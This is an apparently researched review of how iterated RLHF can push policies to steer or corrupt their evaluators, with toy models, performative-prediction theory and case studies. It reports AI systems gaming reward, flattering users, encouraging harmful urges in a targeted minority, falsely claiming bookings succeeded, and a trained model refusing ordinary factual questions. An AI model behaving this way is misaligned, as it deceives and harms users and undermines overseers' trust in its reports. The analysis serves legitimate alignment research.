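a mixture of the reward model's score and the true value. If λk = 1, the policy simply maximises the true value. In the linear simulation in the May version, λ is 0.1 and k is the squared distance of the output from the origin, which is 12 at the target. The mixture there is 1.2 times the true value minus 0.2 times the reward model's score. It would be surprising if a policy trained on that did *not* approach the target. The simulation confirms that the correction points the right way, but it doesn't test whether a policy could find that direction without being given the answer.

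Gauthier and colleagues tried two forms that don't need the true value when the policy selects an output. The May version dropped the error from the formula and penalised any output whose score would change easily. This *practical* form treats overrated and underrated outputs alike, so it discourages the policy from exploring outputs that the reward model undervalues. In a language-model test, it showed no detectable advantage over ordinary training, winning 140 comparisons and losing 135.

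The November version replaces it with a *lookahead* form, which restores the sign of the correction by estimating it instead of looking up the true preference. In the language-model run, the estimated sign was right for 92.9% of candidate outputs, and for 99.6% of those on which the reward model's error was above the median. The method still relies on accurate judgments later, when the developer refits the reward model.

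### The test on a language model

The researchers applied both forms to Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, over 500 rounds of training. In each round, the policy wrote eight candidate answers to a prompt. Ordinary training picked the answer with the highest score, while the FPO versions picked the one with the highest sum of score and correction. The policy then learned to make the chosen answer more likely, and the reward model learned from a comparison between that answer and a reference answer. A frozen copy of the same Llama model replaced human raters.

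They then tested the trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without being told which model had written them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed form against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead form against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
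| Relaxed form against lookahead form | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed form has a large advantage, but it used true preferences to choose among the candidates. A developer who had those preferences could also have picked the best answer directly or given the reward model more examples, so the comparison doesn't show that FPO is the best use of the preferences.

The lookahead form is the fairer test because it had no such help. It won 54.6% of the comparisons that weren't ties, with a p-value of 0.029 on a one-sided test, which considers only whether the new method is better. A two-sided test would give about 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. On the 59 questions that the researchers classed as adversarial, the lookahead form won 21 and lost 17, which could easily be chance.

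The correction substantially affected training. In the lookahead run, it changed which answer the policy learned from in 224 of the 500 rounds. It didn't noticeably affect general ability, since all three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

The relaxed form's result is harder to interpret because the model sometimes declined to answer. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify people's DNA, the ordinarily trained model correctly said that none do, while the relaxed model said it couldn't provide information on the subject. The relaxed model also declined to say what percentage of the brain people use, while the ordinary model gave a false figure of about 2%. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the relaxed model is sometimes too cautious. A cautious model is likely to do better on a test of truthfulness, since refusing to answer avoids stating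 a falsehood.

The stand-in for human preference was also unusual. In the May version, the frozen Llama model rated an answer by the probability it assigned to the wording. Selecting answers by those ratings would therefore favour text that the original model was already likely to write. Some of the relaxed form's advantage may come from keeping the policy close to its starting point, which the standard penalty for moving away from it also does.

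The reported comparisons cover only the three trained models, not the model before training, so they can't show whether ordinary RLHF made its answers worse. A method can beat ordinary RLHF even if ordinary RLHF caused no collapse.

### When ordinary training doesn't collapse

The strongest evidence about the cause of collapse comes from a simulation in which outputs have ten dimensions and the reward model is a small neural network. Ordinary training first moves towards the optimum, then drifts away, while the relaxed form converges on it. In the May version, this pattern held on average over five random seeds. For the November version, Gauthier and colleagues varied the reward model's size and the amount of old data it kept.

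A larger reward model largely removed the collapse. This fits the linear example, where the trouble came from a reward model that couldn't represent a peak. If that reward model had matched both the true value and its slope near the policy's output, an ordinary learner would have settled at a distance of 3.35, as the foresighted one did.

The general formula leads to the same conclusion. If the refitted reward model predicts every judgment perfectly, its error has no gradient at any output. All the influences are then zero, and so is the steering term, so leaving it out changes nothing. The term matters only to the extent that the reward model is still wrong after the refit, either because it is too small or because it no longer fits the relevant examples or was never trained on them.

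Keeping the full training history also let ordinary training approach the optimum. A reward model that still has examples from earlier rounds can compare the policy's current outputs with its earlier, better ones. The reward model in the linear example trains on only one output at a time, so it never learns that the true value was higher closer in.

But Gauthier and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they enlarged the buffer of recent outputs from 1 to 500. A likely reason is that a slowly changing policy produces many similar outputs in a row, so even a large buffer of recent outputs can lack variety. If so, including outputs from well before the policy went wrong matters more than the number of outputs.

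Pooling old data is a simple precaution that also worked well with real language models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that combining the preference data from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives tested, although some overoptimisation remained.

These experiments weaken the paper's claim that dropping the steering term is *the* cause of collapse. In the simulation, ordinary updates dropped the term in every condition, but led to collapse only when the reward model was also too small or kept too little of its history. Dropping the term made the policy vulnerable to those limitations. A developer could respond by adding foresight, using a larger reward model, or keeping more varied data. The last two don't reward the policy for influencing its evaluator.

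That choice may not always be available. People's preferences are complicated, so even a very large reward model will misjudge some outputs, and a policy will eventually produce answers unlike any in its history. Gauthier and colleagues can reasonably reply that no real reward model is large enough. But their experiments don't show how large the remaining problem is for reward models of the size AI companies use.

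### Convexity and the other limits of the evidence

The derivation requires the reward model's loss to be *strongly convex* in its parameters, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. This guarantees a single best fit that changes smoothly with the policy, and an invertible Hessian.

In the November version, Gauthier and colleagues checked the condition at 81 checkpoints of the neural-network simulation, and it failed at every one. Inverting the Hessian can reverse the sign of an output's estimated influence if the loss curves downwards in some direction, and the inverse doesn't exist if the loss is flat in some direction. There may also be several equally good fits, and the one the reward model reaches could depend on its starting point as well as on the policy's data.

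The relaxed form doesn't need the inverse, so it can work where the theorem doesn't apply, as it did in the simulation. That success supports a useful rule of thumb (discounting outputs that the reward model overrates) more than it supports the theorem. The theorem still explains why the rule might help, and it applies fully to reward models that are simple enough.

In the language-model experiment, the researchers trained only the reward model's last layer. This brings the experiment closer to the theory, because the usual loss for comparisons is convex in the weights of a single linear layer. It also severely limits what the reward model can learn from new judgments. The ablations suggest that such a limit makes collapse more likely, so the experiment may overstate how much foresight would help if every layer were trained.

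The researchers also trained each language model only once, with the same random seed. The p-values account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The lookahead form's margin is small enough that a second run could plausibly reverse the order. No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### Letting the reward model anticipate the policy

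Other researchers have also described RLHF as a two-level problem, but they disagree about whether the policy or the reward model should lead. According to Gauthier and colleagues, Makar-Limanov and colleagues introduced the version in which the policy leads with their 2024 method, STA-RLHF. STA-RLHF alternates between the two levels in a nested algorithm, without deriving an explicit effective reward.

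Three years before the collapse paper, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reversed the leader and follower roles in *PARL*. Their leader is the reward model, or the designer who chooses it, and the follower is the policy trained on that reward. They point out that standard RLHF fits the reward model as if the comparisons did not depend on the reward, when a different reward would have produced a different policy, and so different behaviour for people to compare.

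Let ν be the reward model's parameters and θ*(ν) the policy that training on it produces. The reward model's quality is then G(ν, θ*(ν)), which has the same structure as F with the roles exchanged. Standard training again omits part of the gradient, here the part that describes how a change in the reward would change the policy. Chakraborty and colleagues derive this part by the same method, differentiating the follower's best response, and they need a similar assumption, that each reward has a single optimal policy. On simulated robotics tasks, their algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods.

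Because of this order, the policy in *PARL* still maximises the reward it is given and gains nothing from changing the reward model. Only the procedure that fits the reward model accounts for the policy's influence. Such a design could respond to the feedback loop without giving the policy an incentive to control its evaluator.

When Chakraborty and colleagues apply their framework to RLHF, they judge a reward model by how well it predicts people's comparisons of the resulting policy's behaviour. This moves an incentive to the reward model, which can score well by predicting more accurately, but also by leading the policy to behave in ways that are easy to compare. If one robot in each pair falls over and the other doesn't, people's choices are easy to predict, although the reward model may have learned little about what makes a good gait. The robotics results suggest that this was not a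 serious problem on those tasks, but they don't show whether it would be one for a language model.

A third arrangement removes the reward model. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both players are policies. The leader gives an answer, the follower sees it and tries to give a better one, and training compares the two answers directly. The follower can also improve the answers of models it wasn't trained with. The leader has no reward model to steer between rounds, but the method depends on a source of comparisons that represents people's preferences well. A policy that could change that source would again be influencing its evaluator.

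## Whether retraining corrects the evaluator or corrupts it

Refitting a reward model brings its scores closer to its *labels*, the judgments that people or other models have made of particular outputs. This improves the reward model only if the labels are right. In their squared-error analysis, Gauthier and colleagues assume that an output's label is its true value, so the policy can influence which outputs the judge sees but not how the judge labels them. Research on tampering assumes that a system can corrupt the labels too. Bob's ratings of conspiracy content change because the recommender showed it to him, and REALab's readings change because the agent moved a block.

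### What a foresighted policy gains from a refit

With squared error and a constant that shifts all scores together, a refit makes the reward model's average score equal the average label. If z(y, θ) is the label that output y receives when the policy has parameters θ, then

E[r_φ*(y)] = E[z(y, θ)],

where both averages run over the policy's outputs. The full objective F(θ) therefore equals the average *label* minus the penalty for straying.

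When the judges label honestly, F is the average true value, as in the earlier argument for foresight. But a policy that can change the labels can also raise F by making its judges more generous, which is tampering. The objective and the training algorithm are the same in both cases.

The extension to corrupted labels below is not in Gauthier and colleagues' paper, but it follows from the equation above.

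### Uniform shifts and biases towards particular outputs

A corrupted label can be split into three parts:

z(y, θ) = U(y) + b(θ) + s(y).

U(y) is the output's true value. The *uniform shift* b(θ) is the amount by which the policy has made the judge more generous towards everything. The *output bias* s(y) is extra credit that the judge gives to a particular output, for instance because it flatters. The full objective becomes

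F(θ) = E[U(y)] + b(θ) + E[s(y)] − penalty.

A reward model flexible enough to reproduce these labels includes both kinds of corruption in its scores. But b adds the same amount to every score, and a policy gradient depends only on differences between scores. A fixed-evaluator update therefore ignores b, for the same reason that a uniform bonus cancels in decoupled feedback, but it still optimizes for s. An update that counts the policy's whole effect on the evaluator also includes the steering term, which here is ∇b(θ), so it optimizes for both b and s.

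An invented example shows how much the results of the two updates can differ. An assistant can answer plainly, flatter the user, plead for kindness, or do both. Raters score flattering answers 2 points too high. Pleading makes raters more generous to all answers equally, whether or not they plead. Labels rise by 4 points if every answer pleads and by 2 if half do.

| Answer | True value | Value to a fixed-evaluator update | Value to a foresighted update |
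|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | **6** | 6 | 6 |
| Flattering | 5 | **7** | 7 |
| Pleading | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Flattering and pleading | 4 | 6 | **10** |

The fixed-evaluator update leads to flattery. The foresighted update leads to pleading, the worst of the four answers, because it also counts how pleading makes the evaluator more lenient in every other rating.

More generally, what each update pursues depends on the labels:

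| Labels | Fixed-evaluator update | Foresighted update |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The reward model's scores, including any errors left after the refit | Average true value |
| Uniform shift b(θ) | The same as with honest labels | Average true value plus the shift |
| Output bias s(y) | The reward model's scores, including whatever it has learned of the bias | Average true value plus the average bias |

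Foresight is useful in the first row but dangerous in the second. In the third, the bias is learned under either update, so label quality matters more than the choice of update.

Influence over people often combines the two kinds of corruption. A user who receives a lot of flattery may come to like it more, so the bias s depends on the policy. A fixed-evaluator update optimizes for the user's current taste, and for the new taste after the next refit, but creates no incentive to change it. A foresighted update also rewards the policy for strengthening the taste. In the earlier toy example, raters came to like long answers in this way, and foresight made the answers even longer.

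The form of the feedback also matters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. So if a rater becomes equally more generous towards both answers in a pair, the comparison stays the same, but ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up, can rise. A policy trained on comparisons can still gain from a change in the rater that favours some outputs over others.

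### When the bonus for raising one's own score is harmful

Gauthier and colleagues remark that an output gets an implicit bonus if producing it pushes the reward model towards overestimating that output's reward. Whether this bonus rewards corrupting the evaluator depends on the labels. An exact calculation shows this for the reward model described above, provided that weight decay doesn't apply to the constant.

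With the label in place of the true value, the earlier formula for the bonus becomes

−(r(y) − z(y)) · ⟨H⁻¹g, ∇_φ r(y)⟩.

Let e be the direction in parameter space that changes only the constant. Along e, the loss changes at the rate E[r(y) − z(y)]. The gradient of that rate with respect to φ is E[∇_φ r(y)], which is g. Hence He = g and H⁻¹g = e. Raising the constant by 1 raises every score by 1, so the inner product is 1 for every output, and

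bonus for y = z(y) − r(y).

Adding the bonus to the score gives z(y), so the effective reward is simply the label.

The bonus is useful when the labels are accurate, because it goes only to outputs that are better than their scores indicate. If a label is too high, the bonus is harmful because it rewards the policy for a bias that the reward model hasn't learned yet.

A reward model's limitations can protect the policy from its raters' mistakes, and a foresighted update removes that protection. The crude reward model described earlier gives every answer the same score, though one answer is worth 2 and another is worth 8. If raters overrate the worse answer by 9 points, its label is 11. An ordinary update still favours neither answer, because this reward model can't represent the raters' bias. A foresighted update uses effective rewards of 11 and 8, so it favours the worse answer.

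However, FPO would not reward a policy for making its raters more generous by the same amount, b, on every output. Its formula includes the policy's effect on the mix of outputs in the data, but treats each output's label as fixed. Within one refit, b therefore cancels. To reward an increase in b, an update would need a further term for how the labels respond to the policy. A developer could add one unintentionally, for example by letting a user's later ratings count towards an assistant's earlier answers. FPO does still expose a policy to its raters' existing biases.

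The paper's claim that retraining reinforces the errors a policy exploits also makes more sense if the labels are biased. An accurate label would lower an overrated output's score. A label with the same error as the reward model leaves the score unchanged, and a label with a bias the reward model hadn't yet learned raises it.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues study one output bias in detail. *Sycophancy*, in their definition, is agreeing with a user's false belief. They calculate how its frequency changes when a developer trains a policy against a fixed reward model. For weak training of strength β, the change on a given prompt is approximately

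β · Cov(A, r),

the covariance between agreement A and reward r among the original policy's answers. If A is either 0 or 1, sycophancy rises when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the covariance unchanged, so this result also shows a fixed-evaluator update ignoring b while learning s.

The source of the reward difference is less obvious, because raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing a higher average reward for it. The standard model for comparisons converts each preference into log-odds, which give strong preferences more weight. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, and the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The nine mild preferences add up to about 3.6 in favour of agreement, while the strong one contributes about 4.6 in favour of correction.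 If the reward model can reproduce these preferences, the reward is higher on average for correction.

Shapira and colleagues then measured the difference in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

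On most prompts, these reward models favoured the truth, and optimising against them helped. But a policy can do better than its average reward suggests by agreeing only where agreement gets a higher reward. The measurement also tested the reward models, not the labels used to train them, so it can't show how much of the bias came from raters rather than the reward models' own mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, while a separate rater may not share the misconception. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, feedback from a product's users is riskier than feedback from hired raters.

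They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty for agreement on prompts that contain a false belief. With the right penalty, training no longer makes sycophancy more common, and the policy stays as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would have produced. However, the developer needs a reliable detector of agreement. The detector is another evaluator, so a policy trained against it may learn to exploit its errors.

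### A bias that the labels do not contain

A reward model can also learn a bias from accurate labels, as one did with the word "AI" in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues. The researchers made the link between the word and quality extreme by having GPT-4.1-mini write accurate, safe answers that mentioned AI in nearly every sentence, and answers without the word that told users to do harmful things without warning them. They then fine-tuned the policy on both. The policy used the word in 42% of its answers to prompts with the trigger phrase "can you", compared with 12% on other prompts. Twenty people picked the best and worst of four answers to each of about 1,000 prompts. In 36% of cases the best answer contained the word and the worst didn't, and in 1.3% the reverse was true. Those people were right about which answers were better, so the error lay in what the reward model learned from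 their choices.

Two further tests help separate that mistake from the policy's own habits. In the first, Hahm and colleagues replaced their reward model with four public ones, all of which preferred answers without the word "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. Selecting the highest-scoring samples still made the word more common, because this policy's better answers were the ones that contained it, and even a perfect judge would have chosen them.

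The researchers also used the biased comparisons to train reward models for two policies whose good answers had no special link to the word. At the checkpoints with the best answers, the word's frequency had risen from 10% to 21% in one policy and from 11% to 15% in the other. The reward model's mistake therefore does harm even without that link, but far less than the original jump from 19% to 100% suggests. The policies differed in size and family, so the comparison is only rough.

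#### What five rounds of retraining did

Hahm and colleagues also tested whether iterative RLHF would correct the bias. In each round, they sampled new answers from the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the rankings to the old data and fitted a new reward model. They then trained the *initial* policy again, using the new reward model.

| Pairs in the accumulated data | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
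|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred answer contains "AI" | 41% | 22% | 17% |
| Both answers contain "AI" | 3% | 50% | 65% |
| Neither answer contains "AI" | 56% | 28% | 19% |

The word "AI" spread about as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and the fifth largely suppressed it. Once almost every new answer contained the word, it no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones, so the new comparisons did not train the reward model to score answers higher for containing it.

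Retraining on accurate labels did correct the evaluator here, but only after the policy had exploited the error so much that it filled the data. This delay resembles the cycle that Gauthier and colleagues describe. The correction also slowed the improvement in answers in the fifth round. Two reward-modelling methods designed to resist such errors showed a similar tradeoff. They held the word's frequency to at most 59% and 67%, but the resulting policies beat the initial one in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third method, the word's frequency reached 100% and the policy won more than 90% of comparisons.

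The link between the word and quality needn't be common in the data to produce the effect. When the researchers mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, the effect appeared once those pairs made up 5% of it.

### Training on feedback from users

If the labels themselves are biased, further rounds of training reinforce the bias. The clearest demonstration is old and used small models and simulated people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they collected new conversations with the latest policy and trained directly on the new ratings, without a reward model.

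In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. In another, an assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users who couldn't see the failure disliked hearing about it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged harmful urges and the booking assistant claimed that its bookings had succeeded. The model had shown almost none of this behaviour before.

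The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback and left only 2% who rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise that minority from their descriptions and encouraged only them. In this setup, the bias s depends on the user as well as the answer, and it almost disappears when averaged over all users. The trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

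Attempts to repair the feedback had mixed results. Adding safety data changed little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

One setting comes closer to changing the evaluator. Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the assistant's later replies more highly. The model learned to make users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where the model would have more to gain from changing users, but did not find significantly more harm than in conversations of one or two turns. They attribute this to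 unstable training, so the result is weak evidence of what a better training method would do.

The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the study shows that a policy will find and exploit a bias, but not that real users have that bias.

#### Love reactions at Meta

Six months later, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported evidence from real users. The team trained a model for Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot on live traffic, each with at least a million prompts.

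| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in actual Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who weren't leaving. Its helpfulness score also fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate version.

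More reactions might correct the premature goodbyes, because users who want to keep talking have little reason to react warmly to them. Han and colleagues also report that the reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals. More reactions would be less likely to correct this bias because it is in the labels: users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even when the chatbot should refuse. Filtering the data with a safety classifier barely reduced the bias, and the team relied on the separate safety score to counteract it.

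The live test can't separate a bias towards warm replies from users becoming more generous overall, because both would produce more hearts. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so a rise in hearts wasn't evidence that the answers had become more accurate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few weeks before Han and colleagues published their results, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users' ratings had helped to train the update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

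OpenAI first said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum. On May 2, it explained more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

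This is evidence of an output bias in real labels, though OpenAI described its assessment as early and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The same update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. The account doesn't indicate that the model had changed its users' standards, so the episode doesn't show tampering. A fixed-evaluator update would have been enough to produce it.

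The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users and compared the versions using measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If those ratings favour agreeable answers, a more agreeable model will do well in the test for the same reason it did well in training. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it began adding one afterwards.

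## Where a learner that treats its evaluator as fixed ends up

OpenAI broke its feedback loop by restoring an older model. If nobody intervenes, a learner that treats its evaluator as fixed keeps adapting to the evaluator, which keeps changing in response. This process may never settle, and if it does, the result may be good or bad. Researchers have studied both questions most thoroughly for forecasts that affect the events they predict.

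### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions *performative*. When the bank retrains its model, the new model learns from defaults that the old one helped to cause, so the data play the role of the evaluator.

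Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) its loss on a data point z. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

As in the full objective F, θ enters in two places. The *performative optimum* is the θ with the lowest performative risk. Retraining solves an easier problem. It collects data under the current model θₜ, treats them as given, and picks the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θₜ). A *self-consistent point* is a model that this procedure returns unchanged. (The literature calls it "performatively stable".)

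At a self-consistent point, the direct part of the gradient is zero, so a learner that treats its evaluator as fixed stays there, even though the steering term may be large.

### An honest forecast and a manipulative one

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability θ for some event, and the announcement makes the event more likely, so its true probability is 0.2 + 0.5θ. If the forecaster starts by announcing 0, it finds that the event happens 20% of the time. It then announces 0.2, and the probability rises to 0.3. Further rounds give 0.35 and 0.375, and the forecast settles at 0.4, where it matches the true probability.

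If the true probability is q, the forecaster's expected squared error is

(θ − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part penalises inaccuracy. The second reflects how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is one half. At the self-consistent forecast of 0.4, the first part is zero and the second is 0.24.

A foresighted forecaster can do better. Substituting q = 0.2 + 0.5θ simplifies the expression to 0.2 + 0.1θ, which is lowest at θ = 0. The forecaster therefore announces that the event can't happen, but it happens 20% of the time, for an expected error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. This false forecast scores better than the honest one because it makes the event rarer and so easier to predict.

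The score is the same whether the event made rarer is a harm, such as a house fire, or a benefit, such as recovery from illness. In both cases, people who rely on the forecast will believe the event is impossible, although it happens one time in five.

Foresight helped the developer in the linear reward-model example because the refitted score equalled the output's true value. But a forecast's score measures its accuracy, which the forecaster can improve by making the world more predictable.

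### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique self-consistent point if

ε < γ/β.

The three constants describe the data and the loss:

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, the most that the distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The paper measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting the probability moved times the distance it travels.
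- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, a minimum for how sharply it curves upwards as the parameters change. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor.) A sharply curved loss keeps the best fit from moving far when the data change.
- β is the *smoothness* of the loss, a maximum for how fast its slope can change as the data or parameters change.

Each round multiplies the distance to the self-consistent point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, and ε is 0.5 in the example. The distance therefore halves each round, from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1.

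Now let the event respond more strongly, with probability 0.5 + 1.5(θ − 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1. The sensitivity is 1.5, above the threshold of 1. A forecaster that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.65, 0.725 and 0.84, and then to 1, where it stays. Its forecasts are then perfectly accurate, but only because they have turned a nearly even chance into a certainty. If it had started at 0.4, it would have ended at 0. A forecast of 0.5 is also self-consistent, but any small deviation from it grows.

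Nobody chose either extreme, and the forecaster had no incentive to reach one. A foresighted forecaster would also go to an extreme, because the error there is zero. Ignoring the influence therefore keeps the forecast honest in this example but doesn't limit the forecast's effect on the world.

#### Overshooting and self-reinforcement

Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. No forecast matches the outcome it produces, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

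Smaller updates can prevent some of these failures. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson compare full refits with small gradient steps near a self-consistent forecast. Convergence depends on the slope, which is the change in the event's probability per unit change in the forecast. Full refits converge if the slope is between −1 and 1, while small enough gradient steps converge whenever it is below 1.

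When the slope is below −1, full refits overshoot, and small steps prevent that. Small steps only delay the result when the slope is above 1, because the forecast reinforces itself. In the example with a slope of 1.5, a forecaster taking small steps would still drift from 0.6 to 1.

Reusing old data also helps retraining converge. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges on a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone, and can converge faster. In the alternating example, a forecaster that fits all its past outcomes would move towards one half, because those outcomes would include about equal numbers of zeros and ones.

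The same distinction applies to the earlier toy example of answer length. Raters who tire of long answers create a negative slope, and raters who come to like them create a positive one. Both loops settled because the raters' response was weak compared with the penalty for straying, which supplies the curvature γ here. If the credit for length grew more than the penalty with each extra unit of length, every refit would lead to longer answers. A stronger penalty would stop this, but smaller updates wouldn't.

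#### What the theorem requires

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge without any one of strong convexity, smoothness or limited sensitivity. For example, if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can alternate between two extremes, even when the data respond only weakly to the model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise finds no guarantee of convergence when any of these conditions is missing.

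The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore makes the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is more realistic because people respond to a model's predictions, which can be the same for many parameter settings. For iterative RLHF with large models, the original condition helps explain what makes a loop unstable, but it can't be used to prove that a particular loop will settle.

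### How far the settling point can be from the optimum

When the data respond weakly, the self-consistent point must be close to the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit. In the first forecasting example, L is 1 and the bound is 0.5, while the actual distance is 0.4.

This limit can be too loose to be useful. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem with a single self-consistent point that is the *worst* choice available. Their example is abstract, but a bus company can illustrate it. Suppose the company runs θ buses, each bus earns z in fares, and the total cost is θ²/2. Its profit is

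θz − θ²/2.

More buses make the network more useful, so fares per bus rise with the size of the fleet: z = 0.75θ.

Each year the company looks at last year's fares and picks the fleet size that would be most profitable at those fares, which is θ = z. With 8 buses, each bus earns 6, so the company cuts the fleet to 6. Each bus then earns 4.5, so the company cuts the fleet again.

| Year | Buses | Fares per bus | Profit |
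|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each decision is optimal for the fares the company has observed but lowers its profit. Once the company accounts for how fares respond to its fleet size, profit is 0.25θ², so it should run as many buses as it can. The gap between the self-consistent point and the optimum grows without limit as the largest possible fleet grows.

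Retraining converges smoothly here, so convergence is no evidence that the result is good. In this example γ and β are both 1, and the sensitivity ε is 0.75, which satisfies the convergence condition. Miller and colleagues show that such a problem can arise whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. They compare a self-consistent model to a person in an echo chamber, whose ideas win approval only because of who else is there.

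Below γ/2β, the performative risk is convex, provided that the data meet a condition on how they respond to mixtures of models. A learner can then find the optimum by ordinary search, but first has to find out how the data respond. Miller and colleagues propose estimating that response from trials of different models and then optimising against the estimate. The bus company would have to run extra buses long enough to see fares rise, which it would never do under its own rule. Foresighted policy optimisation faces a similar difficulty because it needs information about how people would judge outputs before the refit.

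### Reinforcement learning in a world that responds

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where a policy can change both the rewards and the way its environment behaves. It shows that repeatedly optimising a policy for the environment the previous policy produced converges to a self-consistent policy, if the objective includes a regularising term and the environment responds gradually enough.

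In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) aim for the optimum instead. Their gradient has three parts: the ordinary policy gradient, which takes the environment as given, a part that measures how the policy changes the probabilities of moving between states, and a part that measures how it changes the rewards. The last two parts together make up the steering term here.

They compared their foresighted method with two earlier ones that seek self-consistent policies, using a grid world, 1,000 rounds and 20 random seeds. The foresighted policy reached an average return of about 18 and kept changing throughout. One earlier method's policy almost stopped changing, with differences between rounds below 10⁻¹⁴, but its return stayed near 0. The other fluctuated more without improving much. A developer who judged training by its stability would therefore have preferred the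 worst of the three methods.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental result. The abstract describes convergence to optimal policies, but the theorems allow a gap that more training doesn't remove. In the special case with the tightest limit, this gap can be as large as the maximum reward divided by one minus the discount factor, which is half the range of possible returns. Basu and colleagues note that the gap vanishes if the policy's effect on its environment fades over time. The experimental evidence comes from one small grid world, which they describe as the only benchmark available.

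The method treats every increase in return alike, so its third part would reward tampering if the rewards came from an evaluator the policy could corrupt.

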